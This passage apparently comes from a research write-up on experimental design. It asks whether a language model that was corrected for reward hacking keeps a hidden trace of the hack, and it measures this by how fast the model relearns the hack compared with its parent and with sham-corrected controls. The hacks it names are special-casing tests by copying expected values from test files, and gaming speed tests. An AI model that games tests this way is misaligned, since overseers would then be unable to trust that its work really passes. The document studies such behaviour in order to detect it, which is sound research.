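When A learns both hacks faster, the experimenter can also teach A and C the harmless logging habit, to test whether A learns faster in general or is readier to cheat.

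When A and C are equal, a copy corrected with its lower layers frozen can show whether the test is able to detect a trace. Comparing the probabilities that A and C assign to hacked solutions before relearning would show whether correction suppressed the hack more deeply in A.

### When only a parent checkpoint is available

An outside researcher may have the corrected model and its parent but not the means to repeat the original reinforcement learning. The minimum design teaches both models the old hack and the new one. In the worked example, the ratio is

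R = (30/45) / (60/45) = 0.5,

which recovers the correct saving of one half without B or C. The new hack shows that A now learns more slowly than its parent, and dividing by that slowdown removes it from the comparison.

This works only if correction and familiarity affect both hacks equally. The hypothetical cases below change one assumption at a time. The parent always takes 45 steps on either hack.

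| Case | A, old hack | A, new hack | Saving measured against the parent | True saving from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 60 | 50% | 50% |
| Correction makes the old hack 50% slower to learn than before | 45 | 60 | 25% | 50% |
| No memory, and familiarity helps only with the old hack | 60 | 90 | 33% | 0% |

In the second case, the correction slows the return of special-casing in particular, so the reduced design misses half of the saving. A sham correction of the parent can fix this if the honest solutions suppress special-casing equally in both models. The sham-corrected parent would need 135 steps for the old hack and 90 for the new one, so R would be (45/135) / (60/90), or 0.5 again. The sham correction should be the first addition to the design, because corrective training can be short. If the developer won't release the corrective data, honest solutions to similar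 problems are a reasonable substitute.

A sham correction doesn't help in the third case, where the corrected model's experience with test files makes special-casing easier to learn but doesn't help it invent speed tests. The sham-corrected parent would take 90 steps on either hack, and R would still be 0.67, a saving of one third without any memory. Only related harmless training would expose the mistake. Without that training, the researcher can reduce the risk by choosing a new hack that depends on the same files and problem layout as the old one but doesn't involve copying expected values from the tests.

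With the reduced design, an R well below 1 supports only the conclusion that something in the model's history helps it learn the old hack in particular. That could be memory of the hack or familiarity that happens to make the hack easier to learn. An R near 1 is inconclusive without a sham correction, because suppression could have cancelled the effect of a trace.

The researcher also has only one corrected model, so the result can't show how well the developer's method of correction works in general, but it can show whether this model is unusual. The researcher can give the sham correction to 19 copies of the parent, each with a different seed, and calculate the ratio of old-hack steps to new-hack steps for all 20 models. In the worked example, this ratio is 30/60, or 0.5, for the corrected model and around 1 for the controls. If the corrected model were no different from the controls, it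 would have a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest ratio.
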